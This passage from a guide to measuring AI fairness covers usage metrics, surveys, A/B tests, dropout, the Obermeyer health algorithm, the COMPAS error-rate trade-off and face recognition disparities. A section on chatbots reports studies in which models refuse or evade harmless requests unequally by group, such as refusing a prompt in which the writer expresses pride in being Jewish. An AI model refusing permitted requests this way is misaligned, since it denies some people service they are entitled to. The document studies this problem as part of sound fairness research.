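Mehrotra and colleagues still did not conclude that older users were more satisfied, partly because a leading competitor of Bing showed the same pattern. They applied the third method to a week of the competitor's searches from November 2011, using only page clicks because the data contained little else, and again found older users slightly ahead. Because the two search engines were developed independently, they thought the pattern probably came from the users.

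That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Both search engines could serve younger people worse, for instance because both handle rare queries poorly and younger people make them more often. Page clicks alone are also an ambiguous measure of satisfaction.

Graded utility and successful clicks both depend on how long people stay on a page, so differences in reading speed could affect them. The laboratory research that Mehrotra and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found no substantial difference in reading time between older and younger people, while another found differences when relevant text was mixed with irrelevant text, as it is on many web pages. If reading speed explains the gap, using all three methods does not help much, because they share the same metrics.

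Combining several proxies can help if they go wrong for different reasons. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) recommends treating the proxies as imperfect measurements of one hidden quantity and letting the size of the error vary between groups. For search, at least one of the proxies would have to come from something other than clicks and reading time.

### Asking a sample of each group

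A company can survey a random sample of users and check whether its usage metric predicts their answers equally well in each group. For example, a search company could ask 1,000 younger and 1,000 older users, each after one randomly chosen search, whether they found what they needed.

| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a successful click | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, found what they needed | 540 (90%) | 490 (70%) |
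| Searches without a successful click | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, found what they needed | 160 (40%) | 120 (40%) |
| All who found what they needed | 700 (70%) | 610 (61%) |

Measured by successful clicks, older users are ahead by ten percentage points, but by their own answers they are behind by nine. With samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

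The company can also use the answers to correct its logs, a step called *calibration*. If 75% of older users' searches next month have a successful click, they found what they needed in an estimated 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5% of searches. This estimate is reliable only while the 70% and 40% still hold, so the company must repeat the survey from time to time, especially after it changes the product.

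Large platforms already run surveys like this, mainly to improve recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos the rules identified as good matches were not, according to viewers. A model trained on survey answers raised precision to 63.2% and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%. These figures combine all viewers, but a fairness team would need them for each group.

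*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, gives good reason to expect differences. One platform's predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Several platforms had found that the same model worked better for some users than for others, and that they might need extra survey data to fix this.

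The sample must include the failures. In *Retentive Relevance*, a study at Meta covering 18 countries, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people about randomly chosen videos, including ones they had not watched. A survey limited to watched videos would have the same flaw as matching on successful clicks. The researchers also weighted the answers by age, region and activity to account for people who did not respond. The answers predicted who would return the next day better than usage metrics did, especially among people with little history on the platform. But the researchers asked how likely people were to come back for similar posts, and a fairness team would do better to ask whether the system had met people's needs.

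Weighting cannot fully correct a survey when users' experiences affect whether they answer it. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that customers of a chat service who left no rating had probably had worse experiences than those who left one. If dissatisfied older users skip the survey more often than dissatisfied younger users, it will understate the gap in the table above, even if the company weights the answers by age.

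### Measuring how evenly a change helps people

A team planning a change can avoid some of these problems with an *A/B test*, in which it randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. Slow readers end up with both versions, so reading speed cannot explain why older users with the new version score higher than those with the old one. The test doesn't show whether older users were as well served as younger users before the change.

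Companies usually look at a change's average effect across all users, which can hide harm to some groups. *Beyond ATE* (2025) gives the example of a new interface that makes experienced users more productive but drives newcomers away. If the team knows which group each user belongs to, it should calculate each group's effect directly from the test results. Many companies instead train a model to predict the effect on each individual, then average the predictions over a group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average can differ systematically from the group's true effect, even when the model is correctly specified and uses data from a randomized experiment. One reason is that these models are trained to be accurate across all users and tend to smooth out differences between people.

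Companies often don't know which groups their users belong to, but they can still measure whether a change spreads its benefits evenly. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) does this for thousands of experiments at LinkedIn. It gives the example of a site with ten users who each visit once a day, and a change that doubles total daily visits to 20. Everyone might now visit twice a day, or four people might average 4.25 visits while the other six average 0.5. The average across all ten users is two visits in both cases.

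LinkedIn distinguishes such cases with the *Atkinson index*, which economists use to measure income inequality:

index = 1 − [average of *x*^(1 − ε)]^(1 / (1 − ε)) / (average of *x*)

Here *x* is each person's number of visits, and ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. With ε = 0.5, we average the square roots of the visits, square the result, divide it by the ordinary average and subtract that from 1. The index is 0 if everyone visits twice. In the uneven case it is 1 − 1.56 / 2 = 0.22, so this decision-maker would be just as happy if everyone visited 1.56 times.

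To choose ε, LinkedIn asks people to imagine a site on track for a million weekly visits, with half of the users making 95% of them. It then asks for the lowest total they would accept if that half made only 70% of the visits. An answer of about 750,000 corresponds to ε = 0.5, and a lower answer corresponds to a higher ε.

The researchers compare the index between the two halves of each A/B test. They also estimate the effect on the whole site, since a test may leave people out. For example, if a change helps moderately active members catch up with the most active, inequality falls within the test. But if the test excluded the least active members, they are now further behind the moderately active ones.

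With this approach, LinkedIn found problems that did not show up in averages. One experiment promoted a feature without harming the rest of the site on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn canceled it. By contrast, improvements to the site's speed and reliability especially helped the least active members, who may have slower devices and connections.

However, the index has the same weaknesses as the usage metric it is based on. LinkedIn found that notifications were a powerful way to bring back its least active members, which lowers inequality. Some of those members may have needed the site only rarely, and the index counts their extra visits as progress even if the notifications annoyed them.

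Inequality between individuals is different from disparity between groups. If two people from different groups swap their numbers of visits, overall inequality stays the same, but the gap between the groups can change. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) tested how closely the two are related on Twitter, using likes and retweets for about 174,600 US authors in 2021. On days with more inequality between authors, the average gaps between groups also tended to be larger, with correlations of up to 0.61 for single traits such as age and up to 0.78 for combinations of two traits. The correlations were weaker for the gap between the worst-off and best-off groups, which is the gap that matters most to a fairness team. Some of the relationship may be automatic, because one viral post raises both overall inequality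 and its author's group average.

The index is therefore best used to flag experiments that need a closer look. When LinkedIn finds that an experiment has increased inequality, a core team meets the people who ran it and usually recommends investigating who lost out, for example by comparing results across countries or between members with strong and weak professional networks.

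## People whom the measure leaves out

Logs, surveys and A/B tests cover only the people and events they record. If a system fails a group so badly that its members stop using it, or never get far enough to appear in the data, the data will be missing evidence of that failure. The metric may then show no disparity, or even improve.

### An average that rises when people leave

For example, a new system might have 900 users in group A, for whom it succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 in group B, for whom it succeeds 60% of the time. The average success rate is (810 + 60) / 1,000 = 87%. If 70 members of group B then stop using the system, and it still succeeds 60% of the time for the other 30, the average rises to (810 + 18) / 930 = 89%, although the system works no better for either group.

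A disaggregated evaluation would still show the gap of 30 percentage points, unless the people the system failed had left. Suppose the system always failed for 40 members of group B and always worked for the other 60. If those 40 leave, along with 30 others, group B's success rate rises to 100%, and the group appears better served than group A.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled what happens when a company keeps retraining a system on data from whoever still uses it. In each round, for each group:

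users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay each round falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest version, it equals one minus the error rate. Suppose the error rates stay at 10% for group A and 40% for group B, and 100 newcomers from each group join every round. Group A then levels off at 1,000 users, where it gains and loses 100 per round, while group B levels off at 250.

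Retraining can widen the gap further. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is, so a small group has little influence on the result. As group B shrinks, the model fits it less well, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this *disparity amplification*. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) points out that overall accuracy can meanwhile improve, because the people with the worst results make up a shrinking share of the average.

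Even a system that starts out fair can become unfair. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model outputs a single number for everyone. The right number is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from it. When the groups are the same size, the model outputs 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If chance makes the split 51 to 49, the output moves 0.02 toward the larger group's number. That group's loss falls to 0.96 while the smaller group's rises to 1.04, so the larger group keeps a larger share of its users. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers and partly restore the balance, but under this example's retention rule, in which a share of *e*^(−loss) of each group stays, the imbalance still grows by about 10% per round at first, and the model eventually serves one group at the other's expense.

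This happens only if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, and people are quick enough to leave. A model flexible enough to give each group its own number would avoid the problem.

### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to minimize a worst-case loss instead of the average. Their method, *distributionally robust optimization*, does not need to know who belongs to which group. It minimizes

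*C* × √(average of squared excess loss) + threshold

The excess is how far a case's loss is above the threshold, or zero if the loss is below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 adds nothing to the average, a loss of 0.6 adds 0.01 (0.1 squared), and a loss of 0.9 adds 0.16 (0.4 squared). Training therefore concentrates on the people with the worst results. The team must specify the smallest share of users that any group could make up, and a smaller share makes *C* larger. With the right *C*, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of every group of that size or larger, so reducing it limits how badly the system can serve any of them.

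In a simulation with two groups that the model initially served about equally well, its accuracy for one group usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training. The worst-case method kept it at about 80%.

The researchers also tested text prediction, training simple models on 366,361 tweets in varying mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with help from one of the models, and reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. For African-American English, the worst-case method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. Workers' comments suggested that they valued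 help with slang more than with common words, a preference the training loss did not take into account.

The experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues is better evidence for their training method than for the claim that badly served people leave. The researchers assigned the dialects, so workers may not have spoken the ones they typed in, and workers only said whether they would stop using the tool. People may also keep using a bad system because they have no alternative. The method cannot distinguish a badly served minority from corrupted or unusual data points, since both have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination.

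### Illness that does not become a medical bill

A metric can also miss people because they never received the service it counts. US health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Many choose the patients with commercial algorithms that predict who will need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that one such algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

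The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the next year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

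An audit of the algorithm's cost predictions would have found little wrong. Among patients with the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The error was treating cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Untreated illness generates no bills, so an algorithm that predicted bills accurately had to underestimate the needs of Black patients.

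Breaking the results down by group doesn't help if the answers treated as correct are wrong for one of the groups. The fraud detector from earlier could have this problem. It found 40 of 50 known frauds, a recall of 80%. If ten transactions counted as honest were really frauds that the victims never reported and the detector missed, the true recall would be 40 / 60 = 67%. For a group whose members rarely report fraud, the true recall could be much lower than the team measures.

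To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm probably could not reach 46.5%, because the researchers made the swaps using illnesses that an algorithm would have had to predict.

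The researchers then trained new algorithms on the hospital's own data, changing only what the algorithms predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of patients in the top-scoring 3% were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. Predicting conditions was less effective for finding expensive patients, since the top-scoring group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. But a program meant to help people manage illness has good reason to accept that. Counting illnesses is imperfect too, since it treats a mild illness like a severe one and misses undiagnosed conditions.

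Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* puts the reduction at 84%, from nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients that the algorithm had failed to account for.

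Human review did not solve the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Failures at an earlier stage

Many AI systems work in stages, and a person the system fails at one stage never reaches the next. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of face recognition. A system has to detect a face in a picture before it can identify whose it is. An evaluation that tests identification only on detected faces will miss any disparity in detection.

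Suppose a system processes 1,000 photographs from each of two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faces detected | 980 | 800 |
| Faces correctly identified | 931 | 760 |
| Identified, as a share of detected faces | 95% | 95% |
| Identified, as a share of all photographs | 93.1% | 76% |

The identification scores are equal, but the system fails group 2 more than three times as often. Group 2 could even score higher on identification if the detector misses mainly dark or blurred photographs, because the ones that remain are easier to identify.

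Barocas and colleagues explain that testing the whole system is the easiest way to find disparities that will harm people, while testing each component helps locate the cause. They cite NIST's recommendation to report disparities for every component of a face recognition system and for any other system it depends on. If an outside evaluator has access only to the whole system, the share of all photographs is the more useful figure.

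Where the system is tested also matters. If it controls the entrance to an office, a laboratory test on stored photographs leaves out the lighting at the door, the way people stand, and the guard who decides what to do when the system rejects someone. Even records collected at the door would leave out an employee who has learned to use another entrance.

### Requests that a chatbot refuses

Many fairness audits of chatbots examine only the answers and drop refusals as missing data, so they can leave out people whose questions the model declined to answer. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that refusals are themselves a fairness outcome because they affect who can get information. If a chatbot answers 95% of accepted questions correctly for two groups but refuses 2% of one group's questions and 20%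 of the other's, the first group gets correct answers to 93.1% of its questions and the second to 76%.

The request determines who a refusal harms. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied requests to write harmful things about a group, where refusing protects its members. They inserted 41 groups into 800 templates and sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, all three models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the three groups with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the fewest. Refusals also differed significantly by gender in Gemini and Llama, but not in GPT-4o.

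These findings are fairly reliable for outright refusals, where the automatic classification agreed closely with two human annotators. The classification was much worse at distinguishing full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer. Dropping the refusals from an audit would be a serious mistake. A model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests about one group and 50 of 100 about another, and comply with the rest. With the refusals dropped, every remaining answer is harmful for both groups, so the groups look equal even though the model gave five times as many harmful answers about the second.

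Refusing a harmless request denies someone a service. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. One model in the same family refused a prompt in which the writer expressed pride in being Jewish. Across the 21 models, the refusal rate for harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the compliance rate for harmful ones (−0.03), so a team needs to measure both. Combining them into one refusal rate can also create a false gap between groups, because a group that appears in more of the harmful prompts will have more refusals even if the model treats every group alike.

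A model can also respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and varied the user's stated identity. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were White. The other model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused a request.

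The result depended on what counted as a refusal. Gemma failed to complete a sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these failures were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The self-described White user got the most explicit refusals, 15, while the self-described Black user got the most evasions, 630. Counting only explicit refusals would have made it appear that the White user fared worst. Haq and Saldías attribute the evasions to safety training, but a model might also ask for the full prompt because half a sentence is an unclear request. The gap still matters because the sentences were the same for both users, though one wording for each identity is weak evidence of how the model treats real people.

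When refusals are common, dropping them changes which cases an audit compares. *VISTA* (2026), a study of six models that answer questions about images, found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian faces and 35.4% for Black faces. An analysis of its answers alone would omit about half of the cases with Asian faces. Four of the other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so dropping their refusals would make little difference.

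Refusal gaps may also be shrinking in some model families. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a persona and harmless classification tasks. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time with a Black persona and 4.2% with an able-bodied one. But the White persona had the second-highest rate, at 12.3%, and older models accounted for much of the total. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. However, refusals increased from the first generation of Google's Gemma models to the second. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas, since the choice of model and task mattered more. A team therefore needs to measure refusals in the version it plans to release.

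### Choosing and stating the denominator

Every rate needs a stated denominator. In the example of the 70 users who left, the success rate rose from 87% to 89% because the denominator fell from 1,000 to 930. If the team had counted everyone who started, the overall rate would have fallen to 82.8% (828 of 1,000), and group B's rate would have fallen from 60% to 18%.

That calculation counts every departure as a failure, but some people leave when they have finished what they came to do. It is better to report departures separately for each group and ask a sample of those who left why. The team must know people's groups before they leave, since many will not answer a survey afterwards.

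For a text-prediction tool, the team would start with the moments when a suggestion could have appeared. It would then count, for each group, how often the tool showed nothing, how often a safety filter blocked a suggestion, how often the suggestion was bad, and how many people switched the tool off. For a chatbot, Vladimirova and colleagues recommend reporting how the evaluators defined a refusal, whether they kept refusals in the analysis, and the refusal rate for each group.

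Even complete logs omit people who never tried the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect unmet need because they had medical records as well as bills, but all their patients had insurance and a primary care doctor. To find out who is missing altogether, a team has to compare its users with the population the system is supposed to serve, using a source such as a census or a survey of nonusers.

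## How overall accuracy, precision and recall hide differences between groups

Counting correct results avoids the ambiguity of clicks and acceptances, but the overall score can still hide a system's failure on one group. In an extreme example from Barocas and colleagues, a test set contains 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A case right and every B case wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%.

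Overall accuracy is an average in which each group is weighted by its share of the cases. If a system is right on every case from a group that makes up 90% of the test set and wrong on every case from the group that makes up the other 10%, its overall accuracy is 90% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0%). The score therefore depends on who is in the test set as well as on the system. With 50 cases from each group, the same system would score 50%. Similarly, a language model's average score on a set of questions barely falls if the model often fails in a dialect that few of the questions use.

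### The fraud detector, split by group

Suppose the 1,000 transactions that the fraud detector checked earlier came from two groups of customers:

| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Frauds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Frauds caught | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| False alarms | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 89% | 97% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Precision | 90% | 20% | 67% |
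| False positive rate | 0.5% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

In group B, the detector misses six of the ten frauds, and 16 of its 20 flags are wrong. An honest transaction in B is 16 times as likely to set off a false alarm as one in A. Group B's 89% accuracy obscures these errors because it sounds respectable, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 95%.

The weights also differ from metric to metric. Group B has a weight of one fifth in overall recall, because it has a fifth of the frauds, and one third in overall precision, because it has a third of the flags. This can let a team improve some overall metrics by neglecting a group. If the detector stopped flagging B's transactions, overall precision would rise from 67% to 90% and accuracy from 97% to 98.2%. Overall recall would fall only from 80% to 72%, even though the detector would miss every fraud in group B.

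### Equal precision and recall, unequal false alarms

Splitting one metric by group is not enough, and splitting two may not be either. For example, another detector might screen 1,000 transactions from each of two groups, with fraud four times as common in the second group.

| | 5% fraud | 20% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 50 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 40 | 160 |
| False alarms | 10 | 40 |
| Honest transactions | 950 | 800 |
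| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 5.0% |

Honest transactions in the second group are almost five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the first. A team that checked only precision and recall would miss this difference, because both metrics are the same for the two groups. The second group has more fraud, so the detector flags more of its transactions. A fifth of the flags are wrong in either group, so the second group has more false alarms, spread over fewer honest transactions.

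An identity relates the four quantities. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used it to analyze predictions of reoffending. The *base rate* is how common the true condition is within a group, here the share of the group's transactions that are fraudulent.

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

It holds because the frauds caught, as a share of all transactions, equal base rate × recall, and there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms per fraud caught, or one for every four when precision is 80%. Multiplying the two gives false alarms as a share of all transactions, and dividing by (1 − base rate) gives them as a share of honest transactions. For the first group, the result is 0.05 / 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.80 × 0.80 = 1.1%. For the second, 0.05 / 0.95 becomes 0.20 / 0.80, and the result is 5%.

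Two groups with different base rates and the same precision can't have both the same recall and the same false positive rate, except in some unusual cases. This explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups.

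Chouldechova analyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. With these base rates, equal precision and recall would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants ((0.51 / 0.49) / (0.39 / 0.61) = 1.6). The COMPAS risk score also had higher recall for Black defendants, which widens the gap. The error rates were still clearly unequal at the higher cutoff for "high risk" that ProPublica's critics preferred.

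The base rates may be wrong, because court records leave out crimes that nobody detects. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high compared with the other's, and some of the seemingly unavoidable gap between the groups may come from this error in the data.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores at about the same time. Researchers often call these findings the *impossibility theorem*. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. *FACT* (2020) shows that for the three metrics in the table, prediction doesn't have to be perfect as long as there are no false positives. For example, a detector that caught half of the fraud cases in each group with no false positives would have equal precision, recall and false positive rates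 whatever the base rates, though few real detectors come close to that.

Equal base rates are more common, and a team should check for them before attributing a gap to the theorem. In the first fraud detector, 5% of transactions are fraudulent in both group A and group B. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out equal performance, and the gap between 90% and 40% recall needs another explanation.

### How much an approximate match helps

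The theorem rules out exact equality, which few teams need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a difference of two, five or even ten percentage points between groups may be acceptable, depending on the use. They find that allowing a small margin makes many combinations of precision, recall and false positive rate possible, even when base rates differ moderately.

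They start with a version of the theorem that uses accuracy instead of precision:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

A team knows each group's base rate from its data and can choose the largest gap it will tolerate on each metric. Before training a model, it can then work out which combinations of metric values satisfy all the limits. These combinations are arithmetically possible, but the team's data may not be good enough to train a model that achieves one. Bell and colleagues therefore also searched for models on five datasets, and found some that met several fairness limits at once. This was often easier when the system could select only a few people, as when a lender has a fixed number of loans to give out.

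This argument is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem as a reason to stop looking. But the groups with 5% and 20% fraud would pass a five-point limit on all three metrics, although one false positive rate is almost five times the other. A team that cares about this ratio could reduce it by letting precision differ between the groups. If recall stays at 80% for both groups, but precision is 75% for the first and 85% for the second, the false positive rates become 1.4% and 3.5%. The ratio falls from almost five to 2.5, but precision now differs by ten points.

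### Who bears each error

Which gap to accept depends largely on whom the error harms. If a fraud detector's false alarm freezes someone's rent money and the bank refunds fraud victims in full, the team has good reason to equalize false positive rates first. If the bank refunds nobody and a false alarm only requires the customer to answer a text message, equalizing recall matters more.

Chouldechova analyzes a simple sentencing rule in which defendants rated high risk get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty differs between two groups by the gap in their false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. Suppose the false positive rates are 40% and 20%, and the maximum is two years longer than the minimum. People in the first group who would not reoffend then serve an average of 0.2 × 2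 = 0.4 years, or about five months, more than their counterparts in the second. This harm occurs even if a high-risk rating is equally precise for both groups.

The priorities change when a high score leads to help. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which students will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. A false positive gives a student unneeded tutoring, while a false negative leaves a struggling student without help, so recall is the more important metric to equalize.

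The same error by the same technology can help one person and harm another. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from face recognition. A casino that uses the technology to spot big spenders may offer free hospitality to a stranger who resembles one. At a stadium that uses it to find banned fans, guards may throw out a spectator mistaken for one. When the software fails to recognize an employee at a door, the employee has to try again, but when it fails to recognize a criminal in a photograph, the criminal benefits.

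### Gender Shades and combinations of traits

A team that splits every metric by sex and by skin tone can still miss a disparity that appears only when the two are combined. Suppose a system has an error rate of 20% for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, and makes no errors for darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for women, for men, for darker-skinned people and for lighter-skinned people, so neither split shows a gap. Researchers call groups defined by more than one trait *intersectional*, a term from Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on how Black women's experiences differ from those of women overall and of Black people overall.

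The Gender Shades study of three gender-guessing programs made this problem widely known in AI. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of faces and 4.4% of another. As Barocas and colleagues recount, the researchers built a new collection from the websites of three African parliaments (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), all of which had roughly equal numbers of men and women.

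All three programs had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Follow-up research found that the companies later addressed these disparities. Lighting and pose were fairly constant across the parliamentary photographs, so they were less likely to account for the differences between groups. But the study did not control for age, hairstyle or glasses, so it provided stronger evidence that a disparity existed than of what caused it.

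### NIST's results for face recognition

NIST tests how well software recognizes a person, which is a different task from guessing their gender. The software either decides whether two photographs show the same person (a *one-to-one* comparison) or looks for a person in a database (a *one-to-many* search). In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by a factor of less than three. NIST also reported that the algorithms that treated groups most equally were among the most accurate, so a buyer did not necessarily have to choose between equal treatment and accuracy.

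More recent results still show these gaps. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, reports one-to-one results for an algorithm from March 2023. The threshold was meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among Polish men aged 20 to 35, the software wrongly matched about one pair of different people in 16,000. The rate was one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest, and splitting the results by country, sex or age alone would have understated the problem.

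For its one-to-many results, last updated in December 2025, NIST searches for travelers in a database of about 728,000 border photographs and compares eight groups, defined by two sexes and four regions of birth. For each algorithm, NIST chooses a threshold at which 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return someone else. In one of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so around 40% of such searches returned the wrong person. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. Large gaps are not inevitable, since one algorithm kept the rate for every group to at most three times that of Eastern European women.

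Some of these differences come from the number of people from each group in the database. It contains about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, and more people of the same group means more chances of a false match. If we divide each false positive rate by the number of people in the group, as NIST suggests, the factor of 200 falls to about 60. The same adjustment makes the gap larger for West African women, who number about 11,000. The correction is rough because some algorithms don't compare the new photograph with every stored one.

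Poor photography is a major cause of false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points too low for a tall person. False positives occur even with excellent photographs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

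Tiny false match rates add up in a search. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. Each innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching someone on the list, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alarms. If the false match rate were 100 times as high for one group, and all the visitors and everyone on the list belonged to that group, there would be nearly 500 false alarms a day.

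NIST advises users to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group, but a stricter threshold also causes more false negatives, which may fall mainly on a different group.

### A police search with two thresholds

A British test shows how a threshold can shift errors from one group to another. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers tested the software UK police use to search the Police National Database. They photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

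Without a threshold, the software put the correct photograph first in 99.9% of searches for people who were in the database. But it also returned candidates when the person was not in the database, and all of those were wrong. The researchers therefore also tested thresholds, where a higher number means that a photograph must match more closely to be returned.

| | False positives at threshold 0.8 | Correct person found at threshold 0.9 |
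|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software's overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was 9.9%. Splitting the results by one trait at a time gives 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, which still understates the rate for Black women. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, so the false positive rate would show no difference between groups. However, the software missed more people at this threshold. It missed Black men most often, though the difference between them and Black women was narrowly short of statistical significance.

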